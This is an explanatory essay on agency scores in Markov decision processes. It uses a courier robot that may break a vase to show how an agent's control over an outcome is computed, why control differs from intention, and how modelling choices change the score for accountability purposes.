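# Measuring an agent's agency over outcomes in a Markov decision process, and why control must be separated from intention

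## What it means to have control over an outcome

An autonomous agent is a machine or program that chooses its own actions, such as a self-driving car or a delivery robot. It has control over an outcome if it can make that outcome more or less likely by choosing differently. Computer scientists study this control with Markov decision processes, mathematical models in which the agent's actions and chance together determine what happens next. Much of the interest in measuring control comes from accountability. When a car hits a pedestrian or a robot breaks something, somebody has to work out what part the machine's decisions played.

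Someone investigating a harm needs to ask whether the agent could have made it more or less likely, which is a question about control, and whether the agent acted in order to bring it about, which is a question about intention. An agent can have either control or intention without the other. They are easy to confuse because a person who could have prevented a harm and did not looks, from outside, much like a person who meant it. Somebody who runs a bath also raises the water bill. She has control over the bill, since she could have left the tap shut, but raising it isn't why she opened the tap. A pedestrian who presses a disconnected button at a crossing acts in order to change the lights but has no control over them.

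MacDermott, Fox and colleagues make the same distinction in a post for the Causal Incentives Working Group, which uses causal models to study agents. In their example, Mr Jones can turn his sprinkler on or leave it off, and his choice affects how green his grass becomes. They call this influence. They use "adaptation" for the separate fact that he waters the grass because watering makes it green. The sign of adaptation is that he would probably stop if the grass no longer needed water. Their use of "agency" can mislead, because they mean goal-directed behaviour, while other researchers use the word for control alone.

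The difference between controlling an outcome and intending it matters when assigning blame. Cano Córdoba (2025), in the doctoral thesis *Towards Responsible AI*, notes that courts treat a premeditated act differently from a mistake. Cano Córdoba, Judson and colleagues (2023), in *Analyzing Intentional Behavior in Autonomous Agents under Uncertainty*, want to apply this distinction to machines and separate intentional harm from negligent design and accidents. They find it plausible that a manufacturer should be held to a higher standard when its agent causes harm intentionally than when the harm results from negligence or bad luck. Liability rules were still undeveloped when they wrote, and Cranefield (2026), in *Designing for Accountable Agents*, still calls accountability "conceptually unsettled".

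None of this requires a view on machine minds. Cano Córdoba sets consciousness and free will aside, arguing that much of the theory of intention applies to anything that plans towards goals with limited resources. *Intentionality is a Design Decision* (Chiappetta and Mahari, 2026) also leaves consciousness out, and defines intentionality as a behavioural profile made up of purpose, foresight, volition, commitment over time and coherence. But that profile is a measure of the system as a whole, and someone investigating a broken vase needs to know about that particular outcome.

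### The courier and the vase

A courier robot has to take a parcel from a depot to a customer, and it may break a vase on the way. It can take a short corridor or a long one. In the short corridor it drives either fast, which takes 5 minutes and breaks the vase with probability 0.8, or slow, which takes 9 minutes and breaks it with probability 0.2. In the long corridor it has no further choice, and the trip takes 8 minutes and breaks the vase with probability 0.1.

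Modelling this story as a Markov decision process (MDP) requires listing its states, actions and transition probabilities. A *state* is a full description of the situation at one moment, which Cano Córdoba and colleagues call "one way the world can exist". The courier model has five states: robot at the depot, robot in the short corridor, robot in the long corridor, parcel delivered with the vase broken, and parcel delivered with the vase intact. An *action* is something the agent can do in a state, such as driving fast in the short corridor. A *transition probability* is the chance that a given action in a given state leads to a particular next state. For the fast drive, P(short corridor, drive fast, vase broken) = 0.8.

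| Present state | Action | Next state and its probability | Minutes for the trip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Depot | Take the short corridor | Short corridor (1) | |
| Depot | Take the long corridor | Long corridor (1) | |
| Short corridor | Drive fast | Vase broken (0.8), vase intact (0.2) | 5 |
| Short corridor | Drive slow | Vase broken (0.2), vase intact (0.8) | 9 |
| Long corridor | Drive on | Vase broken (0.1), vase intact (0.9) | 8 |

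"Markov" means that the probability of each next state depends only on the present state and action. The state must therefore include anything that changes these probabilities. If a worn wheel made a collision more likely, "short corridor, worn wheel" would have to be a separate state with its own probabilities. The model also has only one agent that makes choices. Other people in the building, who may step aside or get in the robot's way, are represented only through the transition probabilities. Cano Córdoba and colleagues defend this simplification for the study of a single agent, arguing that it makes no difference to the agent whether a passer-by follows a sophisticated plan or moves at random, as long as the transition probabilities are accurate.

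A *policy* is a rule that picks an action in every state, such as "take the short corridor, and drive fast in it". The rule must cover even states that the robot will never enter. "Take the long corridor, but drive fast if ever in the short one" is therefore a different policy from "take the long corridor, but drive slow if ever in the short one", although a robot that sets out from the depot does the same under both. This is why there are four policies for three ways of delivering the parcel. A policy may also involve chance, such as tossing a fair coin in the short corridor to decide between fast and slow.

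Fixing the policy leaves only chance in the model, so we can calculate how likely a given course of events is. A *trace* is a sequence of states that the agent passes through, such as depot, short corridor, vase broken. Its probability is the product of the probabilities of its steps, which is 1 × 0.8 = 0.8 if the robot drives fast and 1 × 0.2 = 0.2 if it drives slowly. Because both ways of driving can produce the same trace, an investigator needs to know the policy as well as the trace to tell how the robot drove.

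An *outcome* is the event under study, and the model represents it as a set of states. The outcome "vase broken" contains a single state, but outcomes usually contain more. If the states in the courier model also included the route, there would be a broken-vase state for each of the two corridors, and the outcome would contain both. In a model of a car and a pedestrian, the outcome "collision" would contain every state that counts as a collision, whatever the car's speed.

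The *reach probability* is the probability that an agent starting in a given state and following a given policy ever enters one of the outcome's states. It is the sum of the probabilities of the traces that lead there. From the depot, it is 0.8 for the fast drive down the short corridor, 0.2 for the slow drive and 0.1 for the long corridor. For the robot that takes the short corridor and tosses a coin, it is 0.5 × 0.8 + 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.5. This definition sets no deadline, but Cano Córdoba also defines a version with a limit on the number of steps. With a limit of one step, every policy in the example has a reach probability of 0 from the depot, because after one step the robot has only reached a corridor.

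Where the robot starts matters as much as its policy. At the depot, its choices can make the risk of breaking the vase as low as 0.1 or as high as 0.8, so it has a good deal of control over whether the vase breaks. The agency score is the difference between these two risks. Once the robot is in the long corridor, the vase may still break, but the robot no longer has any control over this because the risk is 0.1 whatever it does.

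An investigator can learn little about the robot's control from a broken vase alone, because the vase can break or survive on either route. It survives one fast trip in five and breaks on one trip in ten by the long corridor. Control also depends on what would have happened under the alternatives the robot did not take. Cano Córdoba describes comparing a policy with its rivals as asking "what could the agent do differently?"

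### One machine, two owners

Suppose the robot's owner decides its policy, and the owner is either a courier who wants the parcel delivered quickly or a vandal who wants the vase broken. Both know how long each policy takes and how likely it is to break the vase. The courier sends the robot fast down the short corridor because that takes 5 minutes, the shortest time available. The vandal chooses the same policy because it has the highest chance of breaking the vase, 0.8.

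The vandal intends the breakage as an end. If he wanted it for the insurance money, he would intend it as a means. For the courier it is a side effect. Her robot's behaviour produces it, but it is not part of her reason for choosing that behaviour, and she would be just as satisfied if the vase survived. Many people would still call her choice negligent or worse, since the long corridor would have taken three more minutes and cut the risk from 0.8 to 0.1, but negligence does not require wanting the vase to break.

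The robot has the same amount of control in both cases, because control depends on the transition probabilities and the robot's available choices, and the owner's wishes change neither. Both owners prefer the fast drive, but their second choices differ. The courier would choose the long corridor, at 8 minutes, while the vandal would choose the slow drive down the short corridor, at 0.2. An observer who sees only the fast drive can't detect this difference.

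### Goals that are not in the code

An investigator could identify the intentions of an older kind of program, the belief-desire-intention (BDI) program, by reading it. BDI programs are based on a philosophical theory of how people plan. In *BDI Agents*, Rao and Georgeff (1995) aimed to connect the theory of these programs to their practical implementation. Rao (1996) observed that working systems mostly stored beliefs, desires and intentions as data structures. Theorists had treated them as operators in formal logics, but automated reasoning in those logics was too complex for practical use.

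A typical BDI program stores its beliefs about the world, its goals, a library of ready-made plans, and its intentions, which are the plans it has currently taken up. An interpreter works through these stores and picks the next action. In a vandal's robot of this design, "vase broken" would stand among the goals, and a plan for breaking it among the intentions. The courier's robot would have an entry for the delivery and none for the vase. As Cano Córdoba and colleagues remark, determining intention is easy for such agents, because one can read it off from the code. (The entries are good evidence because the interpreter acts on them. A comment in the source code with the same words would prove much less.)

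They designed their own method for agents that have no explicit goals to inspect. Many modern agents learn their behaviour through reinforcement learning, in which a program tries out actions, receives a numerical reward and gradually shifts towards a policy that earns more of it. Training produces a policy, but no list of which effects are goals and which are by-products. Engineers usually can't rule out harmful behaviour before release either, because formal verification of such software is often infeasible, so agents tend to be examined after they have caused harm.

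Cano Córdoba and colleagues keep the BDI tradition's notion of an intention as a set of states that the agent has committed itself to reaching. Outcomes and intentions are therefore both sets of states in the MDP, and they examine whether the policy behaves as if its goal were to reach a given set. They claim to find only incomplete evidence of intention, partly because an agent that intends an outcome must believe that its actions are a good way to reach it, and a policy contains no record of what the agent believes.

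The courier and the vandal could train their robots with different rewards and still get the same policy. Suppose the courier's robot receives a penalty for every minute and the vandal's a bonus for every broken vase. If training succeeds, both robots learn to take the short corridor from the depot and drive fast in it. Anyone with the training records could tell the two goals apart by the rewards, but not by examining the finished robots alone.

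## The agency score and how to compute it

The agency score at a state is the highest reach probability that any policy in the comparison set achieves from there, minus the lowest. If H(s) stands for the highest reach probability from state s and L(s) for the lowest, then

agency score at s = H(s) − L(s)

The comparison set contains every policy the model allows, unless an investigator has a reason to leave some out. The formula does not include the agent's own policy. A score of 1 means the agent can either guarantee the outcome or rule it out, and a score of 0 means nothing it does changes the outcome's probability. Cano Córdoba and colleagues introduced the measure in 2023 as the "scope of agency", which Cano Córdoba shortened to "agency" in the 2025 thesis.

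### Working backwards through the courier's trip

The calculation starts at the end of the trip, where the robot has nothing left to decide. If the vase is broken, the outcome has already happened, so the highest and lowest reach probabilities are both 1. If the parcel has arrived and the vase is intact, both are 0. The score is 0 in either state.

One step earlier, the robot is in a corridor. In the short corridor it can drive fast, with a risk of 0.8, or slowly, with a risk of 0.2, so the score is 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. In the long corridor it has only one action, with a risk of 0.1, so the score is 0.1 − 0.1 = 0.

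At the depot the robot chooses between the corridors. The policy most likely to break the vase takes the corridor with the larger H, which gives max(0.8, 0.1) = 0.8. The policy least likely to break it takes the corridor with the smaller L, which gives min(0.2, 0.1) = 0.1. The score at the depot is therefore 0.8 − 0.1 = 0.7.

| State | Highest reach probability | Lowest reach probability | Agency score |
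|---|---|---|---|
| Vase broken | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Vase intact | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Short corridor | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Long corridor | 0.1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| Depot | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |

The scores of the two corridors, 0.6 and 0, don't determine the score of the depot. If the long corridor were certain to break the vase, its score would still be 0, but the depot's score would rise to 1 − 0.2 = 0.8. The calculation therefore has to carry H and L back separately and subtract only at the end.

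When a state has only one action, though, its score is the average of the next states' scores, weighted by their probabilities. Suppose the customer tossed a coin to decide which corridor the robot must take. Before the toss, the robot's score would be 0.5 × 0.6 + 0.5 × 0 = 0.3. The robot doesn't control the toss, so its score comes entirely from the speed it may get to choose afterwards.

### Properties of the score

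The score lies between 0 and 1, because H and L are probabilities and H is never smaller than L. It also can't exceed H, so a rare outcome always has a low score. If careful driving cut the risk of a fire from 0.01 to 0.0001, a fire would be a hundred times less likely, but the robot's score for fire would be only 0.0099. The score is the difference between H and L, so anyone who cares about their ratio has to calculate it separately.

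An agent has the same agency score for reaching an outcome as for avoiding it. The probability of avoiding the outcome is 1 minus the probability of reaching it, so the policy that is best for one is worst for the other. Cano Córdoba proves that the two scores are equal for any MDP and any comparison set. At the depot, the probability that the vase survives is at most 0.9 and at least 0.2, so the difference is again 0.7, and the robot has as much control over protecting the vase as over breaking it.

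Adding policies to the comparison set never lowers the score, because a new policy can only raise the maximum, lower the minimum or leave both unchanged. Without the long corridor, the score at the depot would be 0.6. Opening it raises the score to 0.7 because it offers a lower risk than any other route. Adding a medium speed with a risk of 0.5 in the short corridor would not change the score.

If the comparison set is unrestricted, including policies that choose randomly or use memory doesn't change the score. Choosing randomly between two actions averages their reach probabilities, and an average always lies between the lowest and highest values. Memory doesn't help either, because the transition probabilities depend only on the present state and action, so whichever action is best for breaking the vase in the short corridor is best however the robot got there. In *Sound Value Iteration*,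 Quatmann and Katoen (2018) state that, in general, some policy that uses neither memory nor randomness achieves the highest reach probability, and another such policy achieves the lowest.

With a deadline, however, the best action may depend on how many steps are left, so the policy has to depend on that number or the state has to include it. Some restrictions on the comparison set, such as a limit on the average delivery time, can also make it worthwhile to randomize.

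### The effect of a single choice

At the depot the robot chooses only which corridor to take, but the score of 0.7 also covers the speed it may choose later. The effect of the corridor choice alone depends on that speed. If the robot will drive slowly in the short corridor, the risk is 0.2 by that route and 0.1 by the long one, a difference of only 0.1. If it will drive fast, the difference is 0.7.

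Cano Córdoba defines the reach probability after a particular first action when the agent follows a given policy from then on. It is the average of the policy's reach probabilities over the possible next states, weighted by the probability of each state given the first action. Comparing these values across first actions gives the effect of the present choice with later choices held fixed. The agency score also lets the later choices vary.

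The correct agency score for a slow robot depends on why it is slow. If a speed limiter prevents it from driving fast, the model should not include "drive fast" as an action, and the score at the depot is 0.2 − 0.1 = 0.1. If the robot could drive fast but follows a policy that never does, the score remains 0.7.

There is no unique way to divide the 0.7 between the two decisions, because the split depends on which decision we change first. Suppose a robot takes the short corridor and drives fast, and we change its policy one decision at a time until it takes the long corridor and would drive slowly in the short one. If we change the speed first, the risk falls from 0.8 to 0.2, and changing the corridor then lowers it to 0.1, so speed seems to account for 0.6 and the corridor for 0.1. If we change the corridor first, the risk falls directly to 0.1, and speed then seems to account for nothing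 because the robot never enters the short corridor. The score measures the control that the robot has from the depot onwards and does not assign shares of it to particular decisions.

### Two equations for every state

With only four policies, one could also find the score by working out the reach probability of each. Larger models have too many policies for this. Fifty states with three actions each allow 3⁵⁰ policies, or about 7 × 10²³. Computer scientists avoid listing policies by using probabilistic model checking, a family of methods for calculating how likely a system is to satisfy a precisely stated property. *Probabilistic Model Checking Taken by Storm* (Volk, Heck and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes two kinds of query. One tests whether a probability is above or below a threshold and returns yes or no. The other computes the probability itself, such as the highest that any policy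 can achieve. Computing the agency score takes two queries of the second kind, one for H and one for L, and a subtraction.

Both queries rest on the reasoning that gave the table above. In every state of the outcome, H and L are 1. In every other state,

H(s) = the maximum over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · H(s′)

L(s) = the minimum over actions a of Σ P(s, a, s′) · L(s′)

where the sum runs over the possible next states s′. In words, the value of an action is the average value of the states it may lead to, and the value of a state is that of its best action for the purpose. For H the purpose is to reach the outcome, and for L it is to avoid it.

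The courier's trip always ends, so one can solve these equations in a single pass, working backward from the end. Most models contain loops, in which a state's value depends on itself, so their equations may have several solutions. The usual first step is therefore to find the states where the probability is exactly 0.

To find the states where H = 0, one starts with the outcome's states and keeps adding any state in which at least one action can lead into the set. When no more states qualify, those left outside have H = 0, because no policy leads from them to the outcome. For L, one adds a state only if *every* action can lead into the set. The states left outside then have L = 0, because the agent always has an action that is certain to keep it outside. These searches depend only on which transitions are possible, not on their probabilities, so they involve no rounding. A similar search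 finds the states where the probability is exactly 1. In the courier model, the only state with probability 0 is "vase intact" and the only state with probability 1 is "vase broken".

The most common way to find the remaining values is *value iteration*. It starts with a value of 1 for the outcome's states and 0 for all others, then applies the equation to every state in repeated rounds, called sweeps. In the courier model, the first sweep for H sets the short corridor to 0.8 and the long one to 0.1, while the depot stays at 0 because both corridors were at 0 when the sweep began. The second sweep sets the depot to 0.8, and later sweeps change nothing.

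After k sweeps, the values are the highest probabilities of reaching the outcome within k steps, or the lowest if the sweeps compute L. Computing the agency score with a deadline of k steps therefore takes exactly k sweeps. At the depot, this score is 0 for a deadline of one step and 0.7 for two.

*Linear programming*, a standard technique for optimising a sum under linear constraints, finds all the values at once. For H, it finds the smallest values that satisfy H(s) ≥ Σ P(s, a, s′) · H(s′) for every state and action. In the short corridor, H must be at least 0.8 (fast) and at least 0.2 (slow), so its value is 0.8. H is 0.1 in the long corridor and 0.8 at the depot, where it must be at least as large as in either corridor. For L, the values in the states that the search found are first set to 0. The inequalities are reversed, and linear programming finds the largest values that satisfy them.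 This gives 0.2 in the short corridor and 0.1 in both the long corridor and the depot.

According to *Learning Algorithms for Verification of Markov Decision Processes* (2024), linear programming gives exact answers in polynomial time, meaning that the work grows no faster than some fixed power of the model's size. In practice, it often performs worse than other methods on models with more than a few thousand states. Policy iteration starts with some policy and improves it until no better one exists. *Probabilistic Model Checking and Autonomy* (2021) identifies value iteration as the usual choice in model checkers because it is fast and can handle large models. However, someone has to decide when to stop iterating.

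### When to stop the sweeps

Stopping when a sweep hardly changes any value can give badly wrong results if the model contains a slow loop. Suppose the short corridor has a jammed door that opens with probability 1 in 5,000 on each push, and a robot that has chosen this corridor must keep pushing until the door opens. The door will open eventually, so H at the depot is still 0.8.

Value iteration approaches this figure slowly from below, since each sweep closes only one five-thousandth of the remaining distance. If the user stops when a sweep changes no value by more than 0.00001, the calculation ends after about 14,000 sweeps with a result of 0.75. The error is then 0.05, five thousand times the tolerance. L at the depot isn't affected, because its value of 0.1 comes from the long corridor. The agency score is therefore 0.65 instead of 0.7.

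Widely used software has made errors of this kind. Quatmann and Katoen ran value iteration in two model checkers, PRISM and Storm, on a small MDP whose true highest reach probability was 0.75. With a tolerance of 0.000001, both programs returned 0.7248. Tightening the tolerance to 0.00000001 gave a closer result, 0.7497, but the output did not show how close it was.

*Interval iteration* solves the problem by running a second calculation that starts every undecided state at 1 and applies the same equation, so its values can only fall. The true value always lies between the results of the two calculations. The user stops when the two results are less than 2ε apart in every state, where ε is the largest acceptable error, and takes the midpoint, which must be within ε of the true value.

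At the jammed door, the lower value after 14,000 sweeps is 0.75 and the upper value is about 0.81, so the user can see that the answer is still uncertain and run more sweeps. Getting the error below 0.00001 takes about 54,000 sweeps. In the example that had produced 0.7248, interval iteration gave a correct answer after roughly 300,000 sweeps.

Loops in which the agent can wait for ever cause a different problem, because they can stop the upper values from falling. Take away the jammed door and let the robot wait at the depot for as long as it likes. The equation for the depot becomes

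H(depot) = max(H(depot), 0.8, 0.1)

and every number from 0.8 to 1 satisfies it. The calculation from below settles on 0.8, which is correct because waiting never breaks a vase. The calculation from above starts the depot at 1 and leaves it there, since waiting leads back to a state whose value is 1. By the second sweep nothing in the model changes any more, so someone who ran only this calculation and used the obvious stopping rule would report 1. Someone who ran both would have an interval from 0.8 to 1 that never shrinks.

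An *end component* is a set of states in which some policy can keep the agent forever, visiting each state again and again. *Sound Value Iteration for Simple Stochastic Games* (2024) explains that the upper values can settle on a wrong solution only if the model has end components. To prevent this, Quatmann and Katoen describe replacing each end component with a single state and keeping only the actions that lead out of it. For the depot, this means deleting the option to wait, after which the upper value falls to 0.8.

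Deleting the same option when calculating L would give 0.1 instead of the correct lowest reach probability, 0, because a robot that waits at the depot for ever never breaks the vase. The search for states with L = 0, which runs before the first sweep, already handles this case. It also assigns 0 to any other state where the agent could wait for ever without reaching the outcome, so the upper values for L cannot get stuck in such a loop. The robot that may wait has an agency score of 0.8, unless the investigator excludes policies that never deliver the parcel.

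Quatmann and Katoen also developed a method that often needs fewer sweeps than interval iteration. For each starting state, it computes the probability of reaching the outcome within k steps and the probability that the run is still undecided after k steps. From these it calculates the share of decided runs that reached the outcome. The smallest and largest shares across all starting states bound the probability that an undecided run will reach the outcome.

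The jammed door shows how much this can help. Under the policy that takes the short corridor and drives fast, very few trips end within three steps, but 80 per cent of those few end with a broken vase, whether they started at the depot, at the door or in the corridor. Every unfinished trip is in one of these three states, so the upper and lower limits are both exactly 0.8 after three sweeps. The gain is usually far smaller, with a reported average speed-up of about 20 per cent on a large set of benchmarks.

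### Errors in the gap

The agency score is the difference between two calculated numbers, H and L, so their errors can add up. If each is within ε of the truth, the score may be wrong by as much as 2ε. With an error of up to 0.01 in each, H at the depot might be from 0.79 to 0.81 and L from 0.09 to 0.11, so the score would lie between 0.79 − 0.11 = 0.68 and 0.81 − 0.09 = 0.72. If both values are calculated from below, both are too low and their errors may partly cancel, but this isn't guaranteed. At the jammed door only H was wrong, and the score was wrong by the same amount.

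An error of 0.02 hardly matters when the agency score is 0.7, but it matters a great deal when the score is close to 0 and is used as a divisor, as in the intention quotient. The quotient is the agent's own reach probability minus L, divided by the agency score. If L is 0.49, H is 0.51 and the agent's own reach probability is 0.50, the quotient should be 0.5. But if each of these three numbers may be wrong by 0.005, the calculated quotient can be anything from 0 to 1. At the depot, a robot that takes the short corridor and chooses its speed by coin toss has a quotient of (0.5 − 0.1) / 0.7, or about 0.57, and errors of the same size can shift this by at most about 0.014.

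As a rule of thumb, an error of ε in each of the three probabilities can change the quotient by about 2ε divided by the agency score. Getting the quotient to within 0.01 requires an ε of about 0.0035 at the depot, but 0.0001 where the score is 0.02. The tolerance should therefore depend on the score, which must first be estimated with a rough calculation.

### Tools and large models

PRISM, Storm and several other model checkers can calculate H and L. To build a model for Storm, Volk and colleagues use Stormvogel, a Python library. The user provides the starting state, a function that lists the actions available in each state, and a function that returns the possible next states with their probabilities. The library then follows every transition until it finds no new states. The tutorial's example is a children's board game in which the players try to pick all the fruit before a raven reaches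 the orchard. A cut-down version has 90 states and the full game has about 22,500. For the courier robot, the library would start at the depot and find five states.

Storm can also return a policy that achieves the highest or lowest probability. An investigator can use these policies to check that both ends of the gap come from sensible behaviour.

Cano Córdoba and colleagues used another model checker, TEMPEST, for a model of a car and a pedestrian with about 120,000 states and 400,000 transitions. Cano Córdoba reports that each calculation generally took less than a second on an ordinary computer. The calculations are fast largely because each action leads to only a few next states. The survey *Reinforcement Learning* gives the work for one sweep as the number of actions times the square of the number of states, or less if few transitions are possible. For the car's three actions, this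 formula gives about 43 billion operations, while a sweep that skips impossible transitions processes only about 400,000 transitions.

On a poster about the same work, Cano Córdoba and colleagues list the amount of computation needed for model checking among the method's limitations. That amount is polynomial in the number of states, but the number of states grows very quickly as a model becomes more detailed. Adding ten yes-or-no facts about the surroundings can multiply it by 1,024. Adding a second pedestrian who might stand in any of a hundred places multiplies it by 100. Additions like these can easily make a model that now takes a second to check too large to store.

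For such models, Cano Córdoba and colleagues suggest statistical model checking, which replaces the exact calculation with simulated runs. It takes less computation but is less precise. To estimate a policy's reach probability, one simulates the policy many times and takes the fraction of runs in which the outcome occurs. By a standard bound, about 18,500 independent runs are enough to put the estimate within 0.01 of the true value with 95 per cent probability, however many states the model has. Rare outcomes need more runs, because an estimate that may be off by 0.01 is useless when the probability itself is 0.001. It can also be hard to know when to end a run, because a robot that has pushed at the jammed door a thousand times without breaking the vase may still break it later.

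Simulation also requires choosing which policies to simulate. The agency score depends on the best and worst policies, and in a very large model one can only search for good candidates. If the search misses either extreme, the maximum it finds is too low or the minimum is too high. For example, a search that never tried the long corridor would put the score at the depot at 0.8 − 0.2 = 0.6. Apart from sampling error, the search can underestimate the score but not overestimate it, so a high score is good evidence of control, while a low one may only reflect a poor search.

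## Choosing the model, the outcome and the policies to compare

An agency score depends on a model that someone has to build, so two careful investigators can reach very different scores for the same robot. They may disagree about what the robot could perceive, which alternatives are worth comparing, what counts as the outcome, how long to wait for it, how other people behave and how large the risks are. The courier robot scored 0.7 at the depot under one set of assumptions, but some fairly ordinary changes to them reduce its score to 0.

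### What the agent can perceive

Suppose the vase stands behind one of two closed doors, with equal probability, and the robot has to push one open. If it pushes the door in front of the vase, the vase breaks. The position of the vase has to be part of the state, so one of the available policies is "push whichever door the vase is behind". That policy always breaks the vase and the opposite policy never does, so the score is 1 − 0 = 1.

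A robot that can't tell where the vase is can't follow either of these policies. It can push the left door, push the right door or toss a coin, and in each case the vase breaks with probability 0.5. The score over the policies this robot could follow is 0.5 − 0.5 = 0.

To measure the robot's ability to steer the outcome, the calculation has to average over all the situations that would have looked the same to the robot. Suppose an investigator who learns after the accident that the vase stood on the left starts the calculation from that state instead. Pushing left then has a risk of 1 and pushing right a risk of 0, so even the robot that sees nothing gets a score of 1. Its choice did determine the result, but it had no way to steer towards either one.

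The standard model for this is the *partially observable Markov decision process* (POMDP), an MDP with an added rule for what the agent observes in each state. Its policies may depend only on what the agent has observed and done so far. *Tools at the Frontiers of Quantitative Verification* (2024) notes that memory is crucial in a POMDP, unlike in an ordinary MDP. If the robot's sensor identifies the right door 90 per cent of the time, then after one reading the robot can break the vase with probability 0.9 or 0.1, so its score is 0.8. If it takes three independent readings and follows the majority, which requires remembering them, the probabilities become 0.972 and 0.028 and the score rises to 0.944. With no limit on the number of readings, the score can get arbitrarily close to 1, but no policy reaches exactly 1.

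The same issue arises in the collision model of Cano Córdoba and colleagues, in which a parked truck blocks the car's view of a pedestrian. They define a policy as a function of the full state, which includes the pedestrian's position. Unless something else restricts the comparison set, the best and worst policies can respond to a pedestrian the car cannot see, so the score overstates what a car with a blocked view could do. They do list partial observability among the reasons an agent with a given intention may fall short of the best policy.

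Restricting the robot to what it can perceive makes the score much harder to compute. Fijalkow, Ghosh and colleagues (2026), in *Approximating the Reachability Value of Posterior-Deterministic POMDPs*, recall a 2003 proof by Madani and colleagues that no algorithm can compute or even approximate the highest reach probability for every POMDP. *Decisiveness for countable MDPs and insights for NPLCSs and POMDPs* (2020) gives a form of the result for agents that observe nothing and choose a sequence of actions. Suppose we know in advance that either some sequence reaches the outcome with probability at least 0.99, or every sequence reaches it with probability at most 0.01. No algorithm can determine in every case which is true.

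H is hard to compute because the best action depends on the agent's *belief*, meaning the probability of each state given everything the agent has observed and done. Even with two doors there are infinitely many possible beliefs. A computer can search longer and longer plans, and the reach probability of each plan is a lower bound on H, but in general the computer can never rule out that a still longer plan would do much better. The lowest reach probability, L, is more tractable, and the 2020 paper describes a way to approximate it. But no program can approximate the agency score for every POMDP, because we could add L to its answer to approximate H, which is impossible.

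Investigators can still get useful numbers for particular models. *Sound Heuristic Search Value Iteration for Undiscounted POMDPs with Reachability Objectives* (2024) presents an algorithm that keeps a lower and an upper bound on H and tightens them as it runs. Its convergence proof covers only the lower bound, so the gap between the bounds may never close. Fijalkow and colleagues identify a class of POMDPs in which an agent that has once learned the current state never loses track of it. For this class, H can be approximated to any precision. The two-door example belongs to it if nobody moves the vase. Another option is to limit the agent's memory. However, *Limit-sure reachability for small memory policies in POMDPs is NP-complete* (2024) shows that it is NP-complete to decide whether policies with little memory can bring the reach probability arbitrarily close to 1, so no known algorithm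 is fast on every large case.

The ordinary MDP calculation is also worth running first, because it gives an upper limit on the score of an agent with partial information. An agent that sees everything could follow any policy available to one that sees less. A low score therefore shows that the agent had little control, but an agent may have had little control even if the score is high.

### Which policies count as alternatives

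Excluding policies from the comparison set can change the score at the depot to almost anything between 0 and 0.7.

| Policies compared at the depot | Highest reach probability | Lowest reach probability | Agency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| All policies | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.7 |
| Short corridor only | 0.8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
| Average trip of at most 7 minutes | 0.8 | 0.33 | 0.47 |
| No fast driving | 0.2 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
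| Every trip within 7 minutes | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0 |

Under the limit on average trip time, the safest policy is randomized. It drives fast down the short corridor on one trip in three and takes the long corridor on the other two. The average time is (5 + 8 + 8) / 3 = 7 minutes, and the average risk is (0.8 + 0.1 + 0.1) / 3, or about 0.33.

The last row shows how much an interested party could gain from choosing the comparison set. A company that promises delivery within seven minutes might argue that slower trips aren't realistic alternatives. That leaves only the fast drive, so the company can claim that its robot had no control over the vase. The owner of the vase might reply that the robot could have stayed at the depot. Including that option lowers L to 0 and raises the score to 0.8.

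Excluding some policies from the comparison is reasonable. Cano Córdoba and colleagues leave out cars that stop when no pedestrian is within 15 metres, because they consider a comparison with such cars unfair. Without this exclusion, a car that never sets off could have the lowest reach probability, and almost any moving car would appear to have a lot of control. They also mention progress properties, which require an agent to eventually make progress on its task. But their definitions work with any comparison set and include no procedure for choosing one.

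Cano Córdoba says that, ideally, all stakeholders should agree beforehand on the thresholds for a verdict on intention. The argument applies at least as strongly to the set of policies to compare, because after an accident each side can work out which exclusions would help it. A regulator or standards body could fix the list of acceptable alternatives before the machines go into use, much as traffic rules already set speed limits.

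Breaking the rules is a poor reason to exclude a policy, however. Suppose the building forbids fast driving, so the investigator leaves it out of the comparison, but the robot drove fast anyway. The remaining policies have reach probabilities from 0.1 to 0.2, so the score is 0.1, although the robot raised the risk to 0.8. Because the robot's own reach probability is outside the range of the remaining policies, the intention quotient comes out as 7, when it should lie between 0 and 1. Cano Córdoba's thesis avoids this by requiring the comparison set to contain the agent's own policy.

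If the parties can't agree on which policies to compare, the investigator can report two scores, one for the policies that everybody accepts and one with all the disputed policies added. Since adding policies never lowers the score, the score for any compromise will lie between these two.

### How long to wait for the outcome

Suppose the robot passes the vase once a day and can drive carelessly, with a 0.01 risk of breaking it per trip, or carefully, with a risk of 0.001. If p is the risk per trip, the probability that the vase breaks within n trips is 1 − (1 − p)ⁿ.

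| Number of trips | Careless | Careful | Agency score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.010 | 0.001 | 0.009 |
| 10 | 0.096 | 0.010 | 0.086 |
| 100 | 0.634 | 0.095 | 0.539 |
| 255 | 0.923 | 0.225 | 0.698 |
| 1,000 | 1.000 | 0.632 | 0.368 |
| Unlimited | 1 | 1 | 0 |

With unlimited time the score is 0, because a vase that faces even a small risk every day will eventually break. Yet careful driving makes the vase last 1,000 trips on average instead of 100, which most people would call control. The score peaks at about 0.70 for a deadline of 255 trips and falls for longer deadlines, so someone who picks the deadline after seeing the results can get almost any score up to 0.70.

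Cano Córdoba defines goals over unlimited time. This works for the courier, whose trip soon ends, and for a car that drives down one street and leaves the model. For a machine that keeps running, the investigator needs a deadline, which should come from the question under investigation. If the dispute is about damage during the robot's one-year lease, the deadline is one year of trips.

### What counts as the outcome

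Small changes in the definition of the outcome can change the score even if nothing else changes. Suppose the courier model also records the route. The score for "vase broken" is 0.7. The score for "vase broken in the short corridor" is 0.8, because the robot can rule this out by taking the long corridor. If an investigator uses entering the short corridor as a stand-in for danger, the score is 1, because the robot fully decides whether to enter it. The score for "parcel delivered", regardless of what happens to the vase, is 0.

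Adding states to an outcome never lowers H or L, but the gap between them may grow or shrink. Widening the outcome from "broken in the short corridor" to "broken anywhere" leaves H at 0.8 and raises L from 0 to 0.1, so the score falls.

The collision study contains a definition that deserves a closer look. Its model gives positions in metres, with x running along the street from 0 to 60 and y running across it. The pedestrian's y can be anything from 0 to 15, and the car's anything from 3 to 13. With the subscripts p for the pedestrian and c for the car, the printed definition of a collision is

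|x_p − x_c| ≤ 5 or |y_p − y_c| ≤ 5

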